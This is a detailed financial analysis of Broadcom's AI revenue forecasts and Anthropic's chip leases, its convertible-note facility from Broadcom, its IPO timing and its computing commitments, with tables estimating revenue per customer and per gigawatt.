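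Broadcom expects $58 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2026, up 186% from the year before. It forecasts about $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028. In June its guidance for 2027 was "more than" $100 billion, according to Morningstar's *Broadcom*. To reach $115 billion, Broadcom has to average almost $29 billion a quarter, about a third more than the $21.7 billion it expected for the last quarter of fiscal 2026.

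The APA story says Anthropic will contribute about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027, which would be $38.3 billion, but it gives no source for the estimate. APA may have confused this with a figure in the Reuters text on KSL, which says the notes could cover a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion lease. APA misread another detail, writing that Anthropic didn't expect anyone to resell the notes before its IPO, when Anthropic had said it didn't expect to sell any.

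Other estimates come out close to APA's, however:

- The bank Mizuho expected Broadcom to earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, as Tom's Hardware reported in April. The second figure is 37% of $115 billion.
- SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic would account for more than 40% of 2027 AI revenue, when Broadcom's guidance was still "more than $100 billion". That is at least $40 billion.
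- Macquarie, another bank, saw a $40 billion opportunity for Broadcom in Anthropic, according to Insider Monkey's *Broadcom (AVGO) Faces Google Chip Risks*, though not necessarily in a single year.

A third is therefore a reasonable estimate, perhaps slightly low, even if APA arrived at it by accident.

### Google, OpenAI and Meta

Broadcom describes its customers' plans in different units. OpenAI is due to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of its Jalapeño chip in 2027 and over 5 gigawatts in 2028, which Tan said would make it the second-largest XPU customer. Meta is due to take 3 gigawatts across three generations of chips through 2028. For Google, Tan gave only a dollar figure of "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs a year.

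XPUs made up 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter to August, and Tan expects networking to grow as fast as XPUs. If the ratio holds, XPU revenue will be about $84 billion in fiscal 2027 and $168 billion in fiscal 2028. For a rough comparison, the table divides those sums in proportion to the capacity Broadcom forecasts for each customer. It uses the totals of roughly 10 and 20 gigawatts that Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon worked out on the call.

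| Customer | Estimated XPU revenue, fiscal 2027 | Estimated XPU revenue, fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $42 billion | $84 billion |
| OpenAI | $11 billion | At least $42 billion |
| Google, Meta and two others | $31 billion | About $42 billion |

On this estimate, Anthropic accounts for half of Broadcom's XPU revenue in 2027, or 37% of its total AI revenue. Mizuho forecast the same amount using a different method.

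Anthropic's lead also looks fairly safe. Google would spend $31 billion if it bought everything in the last row, and Anthropic could fall a quarter short and still match that. But the estimate assumes that every customer falls short of its plans by the same proportion. Google has its own data centres and can pay for its own chips, so it may take nearly all of its order while Anthropic waits for data centres to be built.

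Tan put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, so Google would be third at best by 2028. He still expects Broadcom's sales to Google to grow.

### Who counts as the customer

Google owns the TPU's architecture, but Broadcom attributes each chip to the company that will use it. Tan said Broadcom had delivered Ironwood "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google", so the same model of chip counts towards either customer. In June he had described the arrangement more loosely, saying in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* that Broadcom is "providing access" to TPU-based computing for Anthropic, which sounds more like a cloud service than a sale.

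Sorting revenue by chip design can make Google look more important to Broadcom than it does in Tan's ranking. AlgeriaTech's *The Filing That Rewrote AI's Supply Chain* reports an HSBC estimate that Google's TPUs bring in about 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue, or $22.1 billion. If the bank counted every TPU, that figure includes the ones Anthropic uses.

Some chips are hard to assign to one customer, even with Tan's method. Tom's Hardware links the gigawatt that Anthropic is installing in 2026 to its cloud agreement with Google, while Broadcom lists it as Anthropic's. If Google bought some of those chips and rented them to Anthropic, either company could reasonably count as the customer.

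The legal buyer is often neither of them but a financing vehicle, which leases the chips to Anthropic.

Anthropic could therefore be Broadcom's largest XPU customer without buying any chips. Broadcom also guarantees part of the vehicles' debt, which is why critics say suppliers are helping to fund their own sales.

### Why 5 gigawatts would bring in only $38 billion

If Broadcom earned $38.3 billion from 5 gigawatts deployed by Anthropic, that would be about $7.7 billion per gigawatt. The June vehicle borrowed about $35 billion for slightly more than 1 gigawatt. Several other figures fall between these two.

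| Source of the figure | Per gigawatt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, as Rasgon recalled it | About $40 billion | Nvidia's sales |
| June vehicle | About $35 billion | Complete racks |
| Tan | $20 billion to $30 billion | Broadcom's sales |
| Mizuho's 2026 estimate, divided by 1 gigawatt | $21 billion | Broadcom's sales to Anthropic |
| Rasgon | $11 billion to $12 billion | Broadcom's forecast AI revenue divided by all planned capacity |
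| One-third estimate, divided by 5 gigawatts | $7.7 billion | Broadcom's sales to Anthropic |

The $35 billion figure is higher than Tan's range because it covers complete racks, which include other companies' parts. If racks cost $35 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom's products make up 57% to 86% of the price. The high-bandwidth memory inside the XPUs isn't part of the gap, because Broadcom includes it in the price of the chip.

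Google's share is harder to judge. Google presumably earns something from a chip based on its architecture, and it may sell some of the racks itself. Its share could be part of the $35 billion, but Tan's $20 billion to $30 billion covers only Broadcom's products, so Google's share can't explain why $7.7 billion is so much lower.

Most of the remaining difference comes from chips that Broadcom hasn't included in its revenue forecast. At Tan's prices, $38.3 billion buys 1.3 to 1.9 gigawatts. Five gigawatts for Anthropic would cost $100 billion to $150 billion, which is most of the $115 billion forecast or more than all of it. Tan told Rasgon that the forecast assumes less than the full planned capacity.

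Tan's reply to Rasgon also confused matters. Rasgon had compared his $11 billion to $12 billion with Nvidia's $40 billion and asked whether his figure was right for Broadcom. Tan answered that an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU and added, "You made my point exactly." Later on the same call, he gave Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho the range of $20 billion to $30 billion. The later answer is more believable because it fits both the price of the June racks and Mizuho's estimate for 2026, when the planned capacity was small enough for Broadcom to ship most of it. Rasgon's figure is low because he divided a cautious revenue forecast by customers' full plans.

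Networking accounts for the smaller gap between Rasgon's figure and $7.7 billion. He divided all of Broadcom's AI revenue, including networking chips sold to companies that don't use its XPUs, by the number of planned gigawatts. XPU revenue alone comes to about $8.4 billion per gigawatt.

Fiscal timing matters much less. Tan said he was using fiscal years for both capacity and revenue. Even if the 5 gigawatts were for calendar 2027, only about two months of deliveries, a sixth of the year, would fall outside fiscal 2027. Anthropic can't fill the gap with stockpiled chips either, because the 5 gigawatts are v8i chips, which Broadcom had only just begun shipping in volume, to Google, by August.

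If Broadcom kept some of the racks and rented them directly to Anthropic, lease accounting might require it to spread the income over the five years of the lease, depending on the terms. But Tan described the forecast as the value of chips that Broadcom will ship, so he probably expects to record most of the revenue at delivery.

Broadcom could therefore meet its 2027 revenue forecast while supplying Anthropic with less than 2 gigawatts. Anthropic's partners are opening data centres at a pace that fits this amount much better than 5 gigawatts.

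Investors have already promised enough money to fund $38 billion of sales. Equibles, summarising Broadcom's 27 October filing, says Broadcom's new guarantee covers "custom AI racks", which suggests that the October vehicle is buying complete racks too. If Broadcom's products make up 57% to 86% of the racks' cost, Broadcom would receive $36 billion to $54 billion of the $63 billion. Some of those racks may arrive after fiscal 2027, but Broadcom will also be delivering the last of the June vehicle's equipment that year.

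### How much Broadcom depends on two customers

Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 63% of the custom-chip capacity that Broadcom's customers plan for 2027, and about 75% for 2028. On the estimates above, they would provide 46% of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027 and 55% in 2028, excluding any networking equipment they buy. They are also the two customers that need help paying for their chips. Tan compared them to "two geniuses" in Outer Mongolia who need money for college, and said the other four customers could fund their own chips.

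Investors disagree about how serious this is. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co called it a concentrated bet, and FN2's *Broadcom Inc. earnings overview* lists customer concentration among the main conditions on Broadcom's growth. Morningstar sees "a diversified customer base", but it also estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI could bring in $200 billion to $400 billion over two years. It forecasts that Broadcom's total AI revenue in fiscal 2027 and 2028 will be $325 billion, so even the low end of that estimate would be about 62% of the total.

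Broadcom's customer base is more diverse than it was when Google dominated its custom-chip sales. Investors had worried that Google would give more TPU work to MediaTek, but Morningstar expects Broadcom to keep most of that work for at least five years. Sales to Anthropic only partly protect Broadcom against losing Google's orders, because Anthropic's chips are TPUs too. If Google chose MediaTek for a future generation that Anthropic also wanted, Broadcom could lose orders from both. Broadcom's chips for OpenAI and Meta don't carry that risk.

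Anthropic could also develop an alternative to Broadcom's chips. The Information has reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing a custom AI chip. A new chip usually takes years to design and produce, so this threatens orders after 2028 more than those for 2027.

Broadcom's main answer is that it has more demand than it can supply. Tan said demand for 2027 "actually exceeds" the $115 billion forecast, and that Broadcom would raise the forecast if it could get more parts. CRN noted that the forecast seemed conservative to some analysts on the call, and Morningstar had already forecast $125 billion for 2027.

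This is a good answer to the worry that Anthropic might take fewer chips because a building is late. Google also uses the v8i and says it is short of chips, so it could probably take some of Anthropic's. Jalapeño would be harder to redirect because Broadcom makes it only for OpenAI. Excess demand would offer less protection if AI companies across the industry earned less than expected. Tan said most of the world's demand for AI computing comes from a "concentrated group" of companies developing the most advanced models, and those companies would be the ones cutting orders.

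### What the next results could settle

Broadcom is due to report its fourth-quarter results on 9 December 2026. Analysts expect revenue of $34.9 billion, according to FN2, almost the same as Broadcom's forecast of $34.8 billion. In September, that forecast disappointed investors, who had expected about $35 billion, and the shares fell almost 2%, SiliconANGLE reported.

The results may not include a new forecast for 2027, because Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said the company didn't intend to update its AI forecasts for 2027 and 2028 every quarter. The annual report that follows could be more informative, because US companies have to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of their revenue. At Mizuho's estimate of $21 billion for 2026, Anthropic would easily pass that threshold. But Broadcom doesn't have to name the customer, and it may treat the financing vehicle or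 a manufacturer as the buyer.

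## Why use debt from a supplier instead of selling shares?

Anthropic did both. It sold more than $170 billion of shares in 2026, about four times what Broadcom agreed to lend. It more likely wanted the loan to help it secure chips, and as a reserve for paying the rent on them, than to make up for a late IPO. The IPO came a few weeks later than many investors expected, but the loan agreement predates any report of a delay and can't supply cash.

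### How late was the IPO?

Anthropic never announced a target date for going public, so any delay is relative to what other people expected. On 1 June, Anthropic said only that its confidential filing gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC's review, depending on market conditions and other factors.

| Date | News or forecast | Listing date it pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Futurum Group's forecast | October at the earliest |
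| 3 September | Betting on Polymarket, a prediction market | 7% chance by 30 September, 88.5% by 31 October |
| 5 September | Reuters report | Days before the US midterm elections of 3 November |
| 29 September | Press reports citing Reuters | After the midterms |
| 26 October | Anthropic published its prospectus | Mid-November at the earliest |
| 19 November | Anthropic listed | – |

Coverage of the 5 September report described the IPO as delayed. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026) reported that the prospectus had slipped to late September, and Gulf Times' *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026) gave mid-October as the earliest start for marketing the shares. But a listing just before the midterms still roughly matched what Futurum Group had predicted in June, and Polymarket prices collected by AllMind show that few bettors expected a September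 listing.

The later delay was more significant, moving the expected listing date past the elections by the end of September, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment. SEC rules also require a company to publish its prospectus at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it presents the shares to investors. Anthropic published on 26 October, so the road show couldn't start before 10 November. The company listed on 19 November.

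The IPO was about three weeks behind the plan reported in early September and seven weeks after October 1, the earliest date in Futurum Group's forecast.

Accounting deadlines may explain part of the wait. US rules generally bar a company from going public on accounts more than about 135 days old, so Anthropic's June accounts would have been too old after about 12 November. Once the listing moved past the elections, Anthropic had little choice but to add third-quarter results, which it did on 2 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that Anthropic could have prepared those results to the required standard by 26 October. The accounting deadlines don't explain why the prospectus missed its late-September date.

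### The loan came first

The loan agreement took effect on 31 March, two months before Anthropic filed its confidential IPO draft and five months before the first reports of a delay to the IPO. News of the loan broke on 1 October, two days after reports that the IPO would not happen before the elections, which may be why people linked the loan to the delay.

Reporters had obtained a copy of the confidential draft, which Deutscher (2026) dates to June in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*. If Reuters took the loan details from that copy, Anthropic had described the loan to regulators about three months before anyone reported a delay.

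The loan would also have helped little during a delay. Anthropic can use money from the notes only for chip rent, most of which probably starts in 2027. KSL reported that the company didn't expect to sell any notes before the IPO. The April deposit had also tied up some of its cash.

Anthropic also wasn't short of cash by the autumn. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. At the second quarter's rate, three weeks of computing cost about $1.3 billion.

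Any explanation for the loan has to fit Anthropic's weaker position in March, when it signed the Broadcom agreement. Anthropic had ended 2025 with $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, and in February it announced a $30 billion share sale. If all of that money had arrived by the signing, Anthropic had about $50 billion, and paying $42 billion would have used up most of it. Its latest valuation was $380 billion, about a quarter of its value at the IPO.

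### What it would have cost to sell shares

Neither company told Reuters why it had chosen convertible notes. One possible reason is dilution, the drop in existing shareholders' percentage ownership when a company issues new shares. Anthropic's value rose so quickly in 2026 that the dilution from a $42 billion share sale would have depended heavily on when the sale took place.

| Price used | Value of Anthropic | New investors' stake for $42 billion |
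|---|---|---|
| February share sale | $380 billion | 10.0% |
| May share sale | $965 billion | 4.2% |
| IPO | About $1.5 trillion | 2.7% |

Each stake is $42 billion divided by the company's value including the new money. At the May valuation, that is 42 ÷ (965 + 42). At the IPO price, the new shares would equal 2.8% of the existing ones.

In March, Anthropic had a good reason to wait to sell shares. Its run-rate revenue more than doubled from $14 billion in mid-February to over $30 billion by 6 April, so managers could reasonably expect a much higher share price in the next sale. Putting off a $42 billion sale for two months could more than halve the stake the company had to give up.

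Debt also costs money. Broadcom's notes carry 9% interest, which on $42 billion would be about $3.9 billion in the first year with compounding. For comparison, the largest class of notes in the June financing vehicle pays 5.75%. At that rate, interest would be about $2.4 billion a year, or $600 million a quarter, which is still slightly more than Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter.

Debt is better for existing shareholders if the share price rises faster than interest builds up. An investor who bought $42 billion of shares at the May 2026 price would have held about $63 billion at the IPO price less than six months later. Existing shareholders would have missed out on that $21 billion gain, whereas half a year's interest on a $42 billion loan at 5.75% is about $1.2 billion. If the shares had instead fallen by a third, the new investors would have lost $14 billion, while a lender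 would still have expected full repayment.

Anthropic's other decisions suggest that dilution wasn't its main worry. In May it sold 6.7% of the company for $65 billion, although large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of that. It had sold 7.9% in February, and it sold a little over 5% in the IPO. Together, the three sales reduced earlier shareholders' stakes by almost a fifth. Managers who accepted that probably didn't borrow from Broadcom just to avoid giving up another 3% or 4% of the company, although giving up 10% in March would have been harder to accept.

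### A convertible note is partly a postponed share sale

The notes may not prevent dilution. If Anthropic does well and Broadcom converts them into shares, the result is like having sold shares at a price agreed earlier. If Anthropic does badly, it still has to repay the notes.

The table compares three ways to cover $1 billion of rent. It assumes that the shares start at $83 and that the note, plus two years of interest at 9%, converts at that price. Each amount is what Anthropic or its other shareholders have given up after two years.

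| Share price after two years | Sell shares for $1 billion | Ordinary loan at 9% | Convertible note at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| $40 | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

On these assumptions, the convertible note is never the cheapest choice, and at $150 it is the most expensive. At that price, Broadcom gets more shares than an ordinary investor would have bought, because interest has added to the debt. A borrower normally accepts this risk in return for a low interest rate, which Anthropic didn't get. The deal makes more sense for Anthropic if the conversion price is well above the market price, or if it never expected to borrow much.

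Convertible notes have already been expensive for Anthropic. According to Rijo, the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 but an operating loss of only $0.7 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the difference to earlier notes, whose accounting cost rose with Anthropic's share price. A similar charge of about $34 billion made up most of the 2025 net loss. The charges used no cash, but they reflect value that passed to the noteholders. Amazon, which bought $8 billion of convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, marked up its preferred stock in Anthropic by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

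The date of the Broadcom agreement adds another risk. In February, Anthropic's shares were worth roughly $23 each, on the same basis as the $55 estimated for May. If the agreement fixed the conversion price near $23, the $42 billion of notes would convert into about 9% of Anthropic, worth some $150 billion at the IPO price. Such a fixed price is unlikely, because Anthropic would have struggled to treat that term as immaterial. A price linked to the market value when each note is issued, or to the IPO, seems more plausible. In that case, Anthropic did avoid selling at March's low valuation.

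### Matching payments to the life of the chips

Companies often pay for equipment over the years they expect to use it. A delivery firm might pay for a van over five years because the van should earn money for about that long. Anthropic's five-year leases work the same way, and Epoch AI notes that with the leases, Anthropic didn't have to come up with $35 billion in cash for the first gigawatt.

Selling shares is a poor way to pay for chips, because the new shareholders keep their part of the company permanently, while the chips may be outdated in five years. Anthropic would have to raise money again for each new generation of chips.

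But this argument supports the leases, not Broadcom's notes. The lease already spreads the cost over the chips' working life, and a note delays payment further. The average annual rent on the $125.2 billion lease is about $25 billion before interest. If Anthropic paid one year's rent with notes and left them unpaid for five years, it would owe about $39 billion. By then, it might have returned the chips and have new ones to pay for as well.

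### Borrowing on Broadcom's credit

Anthropic has grown quickly but has only a short record for lenders to judge. Broadcom is older, sells to more kinds of customers and has steadier cash flow. Broadcom's backstop let the senior lenders to the June vehicle rely on its finances as well as Anthropic's.

Such help was more valuable in early 2026. According to Epoch AI, investors and companies arranged much of the financing for Anthropic's build-out then, before its revenue surged. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

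Broadcom has described its role as helping customers find money. In Broadcom's October announcement of the $63 billion vehicle, Hock Tan said the deal showed "there is capital available to finance such growth" and that Broadcom was in a unique position to make this possible. Tan was promoting the deal, but the interest rates in June support his claim, since lenders charged much less on the debt that Broadcom backed.

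Anthropic borrows on Broadcom's credit when it leases through the vehicles, but it gets little of that benefit from the convertible notes. On the notes, it pays Broadcom 9%, which is about what lenders charged without Broadcom's support and 3.25 percentage points more than the 5.75% investors accepted with it. On $42 billion, that difference is about $1.4 billion a year.

### Securing the chips

Anthropic has been clearest about its need for computing capacity. Forlini reports that it told investors its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and that it competes for this with some of the world's richest technology companies. In April, Anthropic cited "extraordinary demand from customers" as a reason for its agreement with Google and Broadcom. It hasn't said that it needed a loan to get the chips, so that is an inference.

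In March, Broadcom had to decide whether to order wafers, memory and other parts for a customer whose commitments were several times its annual revenue. Almazora puts Anthropic's Broadcom-related equipment leases at about $161.2 billion. This total probably covers both the $125.2 billion lease and the first gigawatt, because the $36 billion difference is close to the first gigawatt's cost. Neither side can cancel these leases unless the other defaults. Agreeing in advance on how Anthropic could pay during a difficult period would have made it easier for both companies to sign.

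Broadcom may also have been protecting itself. It has promised to cover part of the losses on the two financing vehicles if Anthropic defaults, up to about $72.5 billion in total. It is unclear whether the notes can cover rent on the chips in those vehicles. If they can, Broadcom could accept a few billion dollars in notes to prevent a missed payment that might cost it much more.

A long commitment also lowers the price Anthropic pays for computing. The company told investors that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the third quarter's $5.0 billion of short-term contracts cost 50% more than long-term ones (an arbitrary figure), Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra in three months. A full year's interest on $18 billion of notes at 9% would be about $1.6 billion.

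Suppliers usually prefer cash to a promise to pay later. Anthropic could have offered more cash after its May share sale, which might have given it a stronger claim on scarce chips. But Broadcom had other reasons to lend. In The Information, Campbell and Pau described the June financing vehicle as a risky way for Broadcom to increase demand for its chips, and a bigger gamble than similar financing was for the richer Nvidia. If Broadcom was eager to sell, Anthropic may not have needed the loan to secure its place in the queue. It may have accepted because the offer was useful and cost little until it borrowed.

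### A reserve for a bad year

The notes look most like a reserve, though Anthropic hasn't described them that way. It arranged them long before it needed them, planned to issue none before the IPO, and accepted a 9% rate that makes them unattractive for everyday borrowing. A company that simply wanted cheaper money probably wouldn't have accepted that rate.

Anthropic has good reason to want a reserve, because its revenue can fall much faster than its costs. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts and could cut their spending at any time. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Anthropic must pay about 80% of the $518 billion of computing commitments in the June draft even if it doesn't use the capacity.

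If revenue came in $5 billion below plan in one quarter, Anthropic could pay $5 billion of Broadcom rent with notes and keep that cash for salaries, electricity and other suppliers. It could repay Broadcom when sales recovered, or let the debt grow. The facility could cover eight such quarters, as long as Anthropic owed Broadcom enough rent and hadn't defaulted.

Those conditions limit the reserve's value in a crisis. If sales collapsed, Anthropic could also lose the new TPU capacity under the commercial-performance condition that Tom's Hardware reported. Cash is more dependable because Anthropic can spend it on anything. Anthropic also has a separate credit agreement, which Rijo lists among the contracts published with the prospectus.

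The reserve was more useful in March, when Anthropic had perhaps $50 billion, than in October, when it had well over $100 billion. In March, Anthropic was preparing for rent that would begin in 2027, and it couldn't be sure how much money it would raise before then. The need for a reserve therefore fits the dates better than the theory about the IPO.

### Google and Amazon offer money too

Other suppliers besides Broadcom have promised to finance Anthropic. Broadcom's loan and the offers from Google and Amazon that Forlini lists total $77 billion.

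| Supplier | Amount available | Form | What makes it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | Convertible notes, only for chip rent | Rent falling due |
| Google | Up to $20 billion | Unclear | Milestones, including revenue targets |
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion | Shares, now that Anthropic has listed | Amazon delivering computing capacity |

The Google and Amazon figures are probably what remains of larger promises. Amazon originally offered up to $20 billion and used $5 billion of that to buy shares in May. Rijo reports that Google could tie $30 billion to revenue targets, $10 billion more than Forlini reports. The May share sale may explain the difference. It included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, of which Anthropic identified only Amazon's $5 billion. If Google supplied the other $10 billion, its remaining promise would be $20 billion.

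Amazon's arrangement shows that a supplier's loan can easily turn into a share sale. Amazon would have provided the money by buying convertible notes before the IPO, but now buys ordinary shares instead, as long as it stays below its ownership cap. The offer expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing. The money becomes available only as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so Anthropic can't count on it if Amazon's data centres are late.

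Broadcom's offer is larger than Google's or Amazon's relative to what Anthropic has agreed to pay. It equals about 34% of the $125.2 billion lease, while Google's $20 billion is 16% of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, and Amazon's $15 billion is 14% of its minimum payments to Amazon. But Amazon had already invested $18 billion, which brings its support to $33 billion, or 30% of Anthropic's minimum payments. Broadcom may have offered a larger loan partly because it hadn't already invested on that scale.

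Of the three offers, only Broadcom's is much use as a reserve if revenue disappoints while rent is still due.

### Does Anthropic still need the loan?

The IPO raised $81.3 billion, but a small part of that went to existing shareholders who sold their shares. They were selling about 3% of the shares in the offering Anthropic proposed on 17 November. If the final offering had the same proportions, Anthropic received about $79 billion before bank fees. The proposal also let the banks buy up to 15% more shares from Anthropic, which would be worth another $12 billion based on the final offering.

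Companies usually describe only broad uses for IPO money in a prospectus, leaving managers free to choose particular projects. Computing is the obvious use for Anthropic's IPO money. On 2 November, the company reported about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The IPO money would cover about 9% of that total.

Anthropic needs Broadcom's notes much less than it did in March. Adding $79 billion to the $131 billion that Mowshowitz found in the prospectus gives about $210 billion, five times the size of the facility, before subtracting whatever Anthropic has spent since. If Anthropic earns 4% on its cash, borrowing the full $42 billion while keeping the same amount in the bank would cost about $2.2 billion a year.

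As a listed company, Anthropic can also raise money more quickly by selling more shares or issuing convertible bonds to ordinary investors. The bonds would probably carry a much lower rate than 9%. But investors are least willing to buy when a company is in trouble. If Anthropic's revenue and share price fell together, it might find it easier to use Broadcom's promise to accept notes than to raise money in the stock market, provided it hadn't defaulted.

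Keeping that promise available ties up some of Anthropic's cash in the restricted account. If the deposit is small, the facility is cheap insurance, even for a company with $210 billion. If the deposit is many billions of dollars and Anthropic could get it back by cancelling the facility, cancelling might be better.

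## Can Anthropic meet the payments, and who loses if it cannot?

Anthropic can probably meet its commitments until about 2030 even if its revenue stops growing, because it has more than $200 billion to draw on. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the money would run out around mid-2029. Anthropic's shareholders would take losses first, then the investors who lent against its chips without Broadcom's support, and then Broadcom.

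### The third-quarter results

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Operating expenses rose faster than revenue, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, so Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

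Most of the extra cost was computing. Dina puts the computing bill at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. The bill rose by about $4.3 billion in one quarter, equal to 80% of the increase in revenue. Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, Anthropic made an operating profit of $2.5 billion, slightly more than in the second quarter, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

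The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion. Of this, $21.9 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and lets the lender exchange the debt for 10 million shares. At $100 a share, those shares are worth $1 billion. If the price rises to $300, the company has promised the lender shares worth $3 billion, so it records a $2 billion charge without paying out any cash.

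The most likely source of the charge is the notes that Amazon bought for $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025, though this is unconfirmed. Cape Fear Advisors describes those notes as now converting into non-voting preferred shares, and any that had converted by July wouldn't have added to the third-quarter charge. The Broadcom notes aren't the source, since Anthropic didn't expect to issue any of them before its IPO.

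The operating result is the better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its rent. Mowshowitz considers the old notes effectively converted, and the charges should stop once the notes formally become shares. The charges could return if Anthropic issued notes to Broadcom and accounted for them in the same way, and its share price then rose.

### Why short-term computing costs more

Anthropic normally arranges capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Demand in the third quarter was higher than expected, so it needed more capacity than it had arranged, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). It spent $5.0 billion, about half its computing bill, on short-term commitments.

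A supplier with spare chips during a shortage can charge a high price. It also has to recover its costs quickly, since the customer may soon leave. Anthropic hasn't published the premium it paid, but a 13% premium would account for the whole operating loss.

The actual premium may be much higher. SpaceX charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for a little over 300 megawatts at its Colossus data centre, or almost $50 billion a year per gigawatt. Anthropic's rent on the first financing vehicle's TPUs should be about $8 billion a year per gigawatt. The SpaceX price includes the building, electricity and staff, and the chips are different, but these differences probably don't explain a sixfold gap. Either side can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic may class it as short-term. If so, it could account for up to $3.75 billion of the $5.0 billion.

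Anthropic told investors that it would replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as Anthropic Direct data centres open. According to Dina, TechCrunch thought the drop in margins was more likely to be temporary than lasting. That is plausible, but margins probably won't improve before mid-2027, when River Bend is due to open.

Moving to Anthropic Direct should improve Anthropic's results in a good year but make a bad year more dangerous, because Anthropic has to keep paying for a five-year lease even if customers leave. It can drop a short-term contract, though more expensive, within months.

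### Reconciling the commitment totals

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $321 billion to $895 billion. They come from different dates and count different contracts.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $321.4 billion | 30 June 2026 | Leases signed but not yet started |
| $518 billion | June draft of the prospectus | Computing commitments, about 80% payable even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity |
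| $542 billion to $567 billion | Before the third-quarter update | Probably about $417 billion of firm contracts plus an estimate for future TPUs |
| Up to $750 billion | Draft reported on 21 October | "Potential" commitments, probably including the TPU estimate |
| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus, 2 November | Purchases and leases, including some signed after 30 September |

The $321.4 billion is the narrowest figure. It leaves out $265.6 billion of minimum purchases that Anthropic had agreed to by the end of June. The two add up to $587 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the prospectus's measures overlap, so that total may count some contracts twice.

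The range of $542 billion to $567 billion comes from Forlini. Subtracting Anthropic's estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031 leaves $417 billion at both ends. This is close to 80% of $518 billion, so the range may combine the payments Anthropic couldn't avoid with the TPUs it expected to add, though the match could be a coincidence.

*Anthropic's IPO spotlight falls on its potential US$750 billion AI compute tab* (Li, 2026) puts the company's potential compute bill at $750 billion. The June leases, the June purchase commitments and the top of the TPU estimate add up to $737 billion, which would explain most of that figure.

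After 30 June, Anthropic signed or enlarged contracts worth about $245 billion. Added to the $587 billion, these come to about $832 billion, close to the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz took from the October prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) also uses the $800 billion figure.

The November total of $895.4 billion is the best one to use because it is the latest and most complete. Deutscher reports that leases with Google and Broadcom make up nearly a third of it. The company figures support this, since Broadcom-related leases of $161.2 billion and Google's minimum of $121.3 billion come to 32% of the total. She also lists Oracle, Amazon and SpaceX as each having a deal worth more than $100 billion.

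This total could change. About $213.8 billion of it is in contracts that are conditional or can still be cancelled, which leaves around $682 billion of firmer commitments. Anthropic also estimates that contracts without a fixed price could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, which could bring the total above $1 trillion.

The payments are spread over almost 20 years. Anthropic expects to pay about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. In the 12 months from 30 September 2026, it owes $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

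### The TPU lease compared with revenue

The $125.2 billion TPU lease comes to about $6.3 billion a quarter, or 37% of third-quarter revenue, if Anthropic pays it evenly over five years. The table shows how the burden changes if revenue doubles, stays flat or halves. The last column subtracts from revenue the rent, excluding interest, and $4.6 billion of other cash costs, the amount Anthropic spent on everything except computing in the third quarter.

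| Quarterly revenue | Rent as a share of revenue | Share with 6% interest | Left for all other computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to $33.9 billion | 18% | 22% | $23.1 billion |
| Stays at $17.0 billion | 37% | 43% | $6.1 billion |
| Halves to $8.5 billion | 74% | 86% | $2.4 billion short |

These figures assume the whole lease is running. But rent should start in 2027 and rise as racks arrive, so Anthropic has time to grow first. At the third quarter's growth rate, revenue would double in less than six months.

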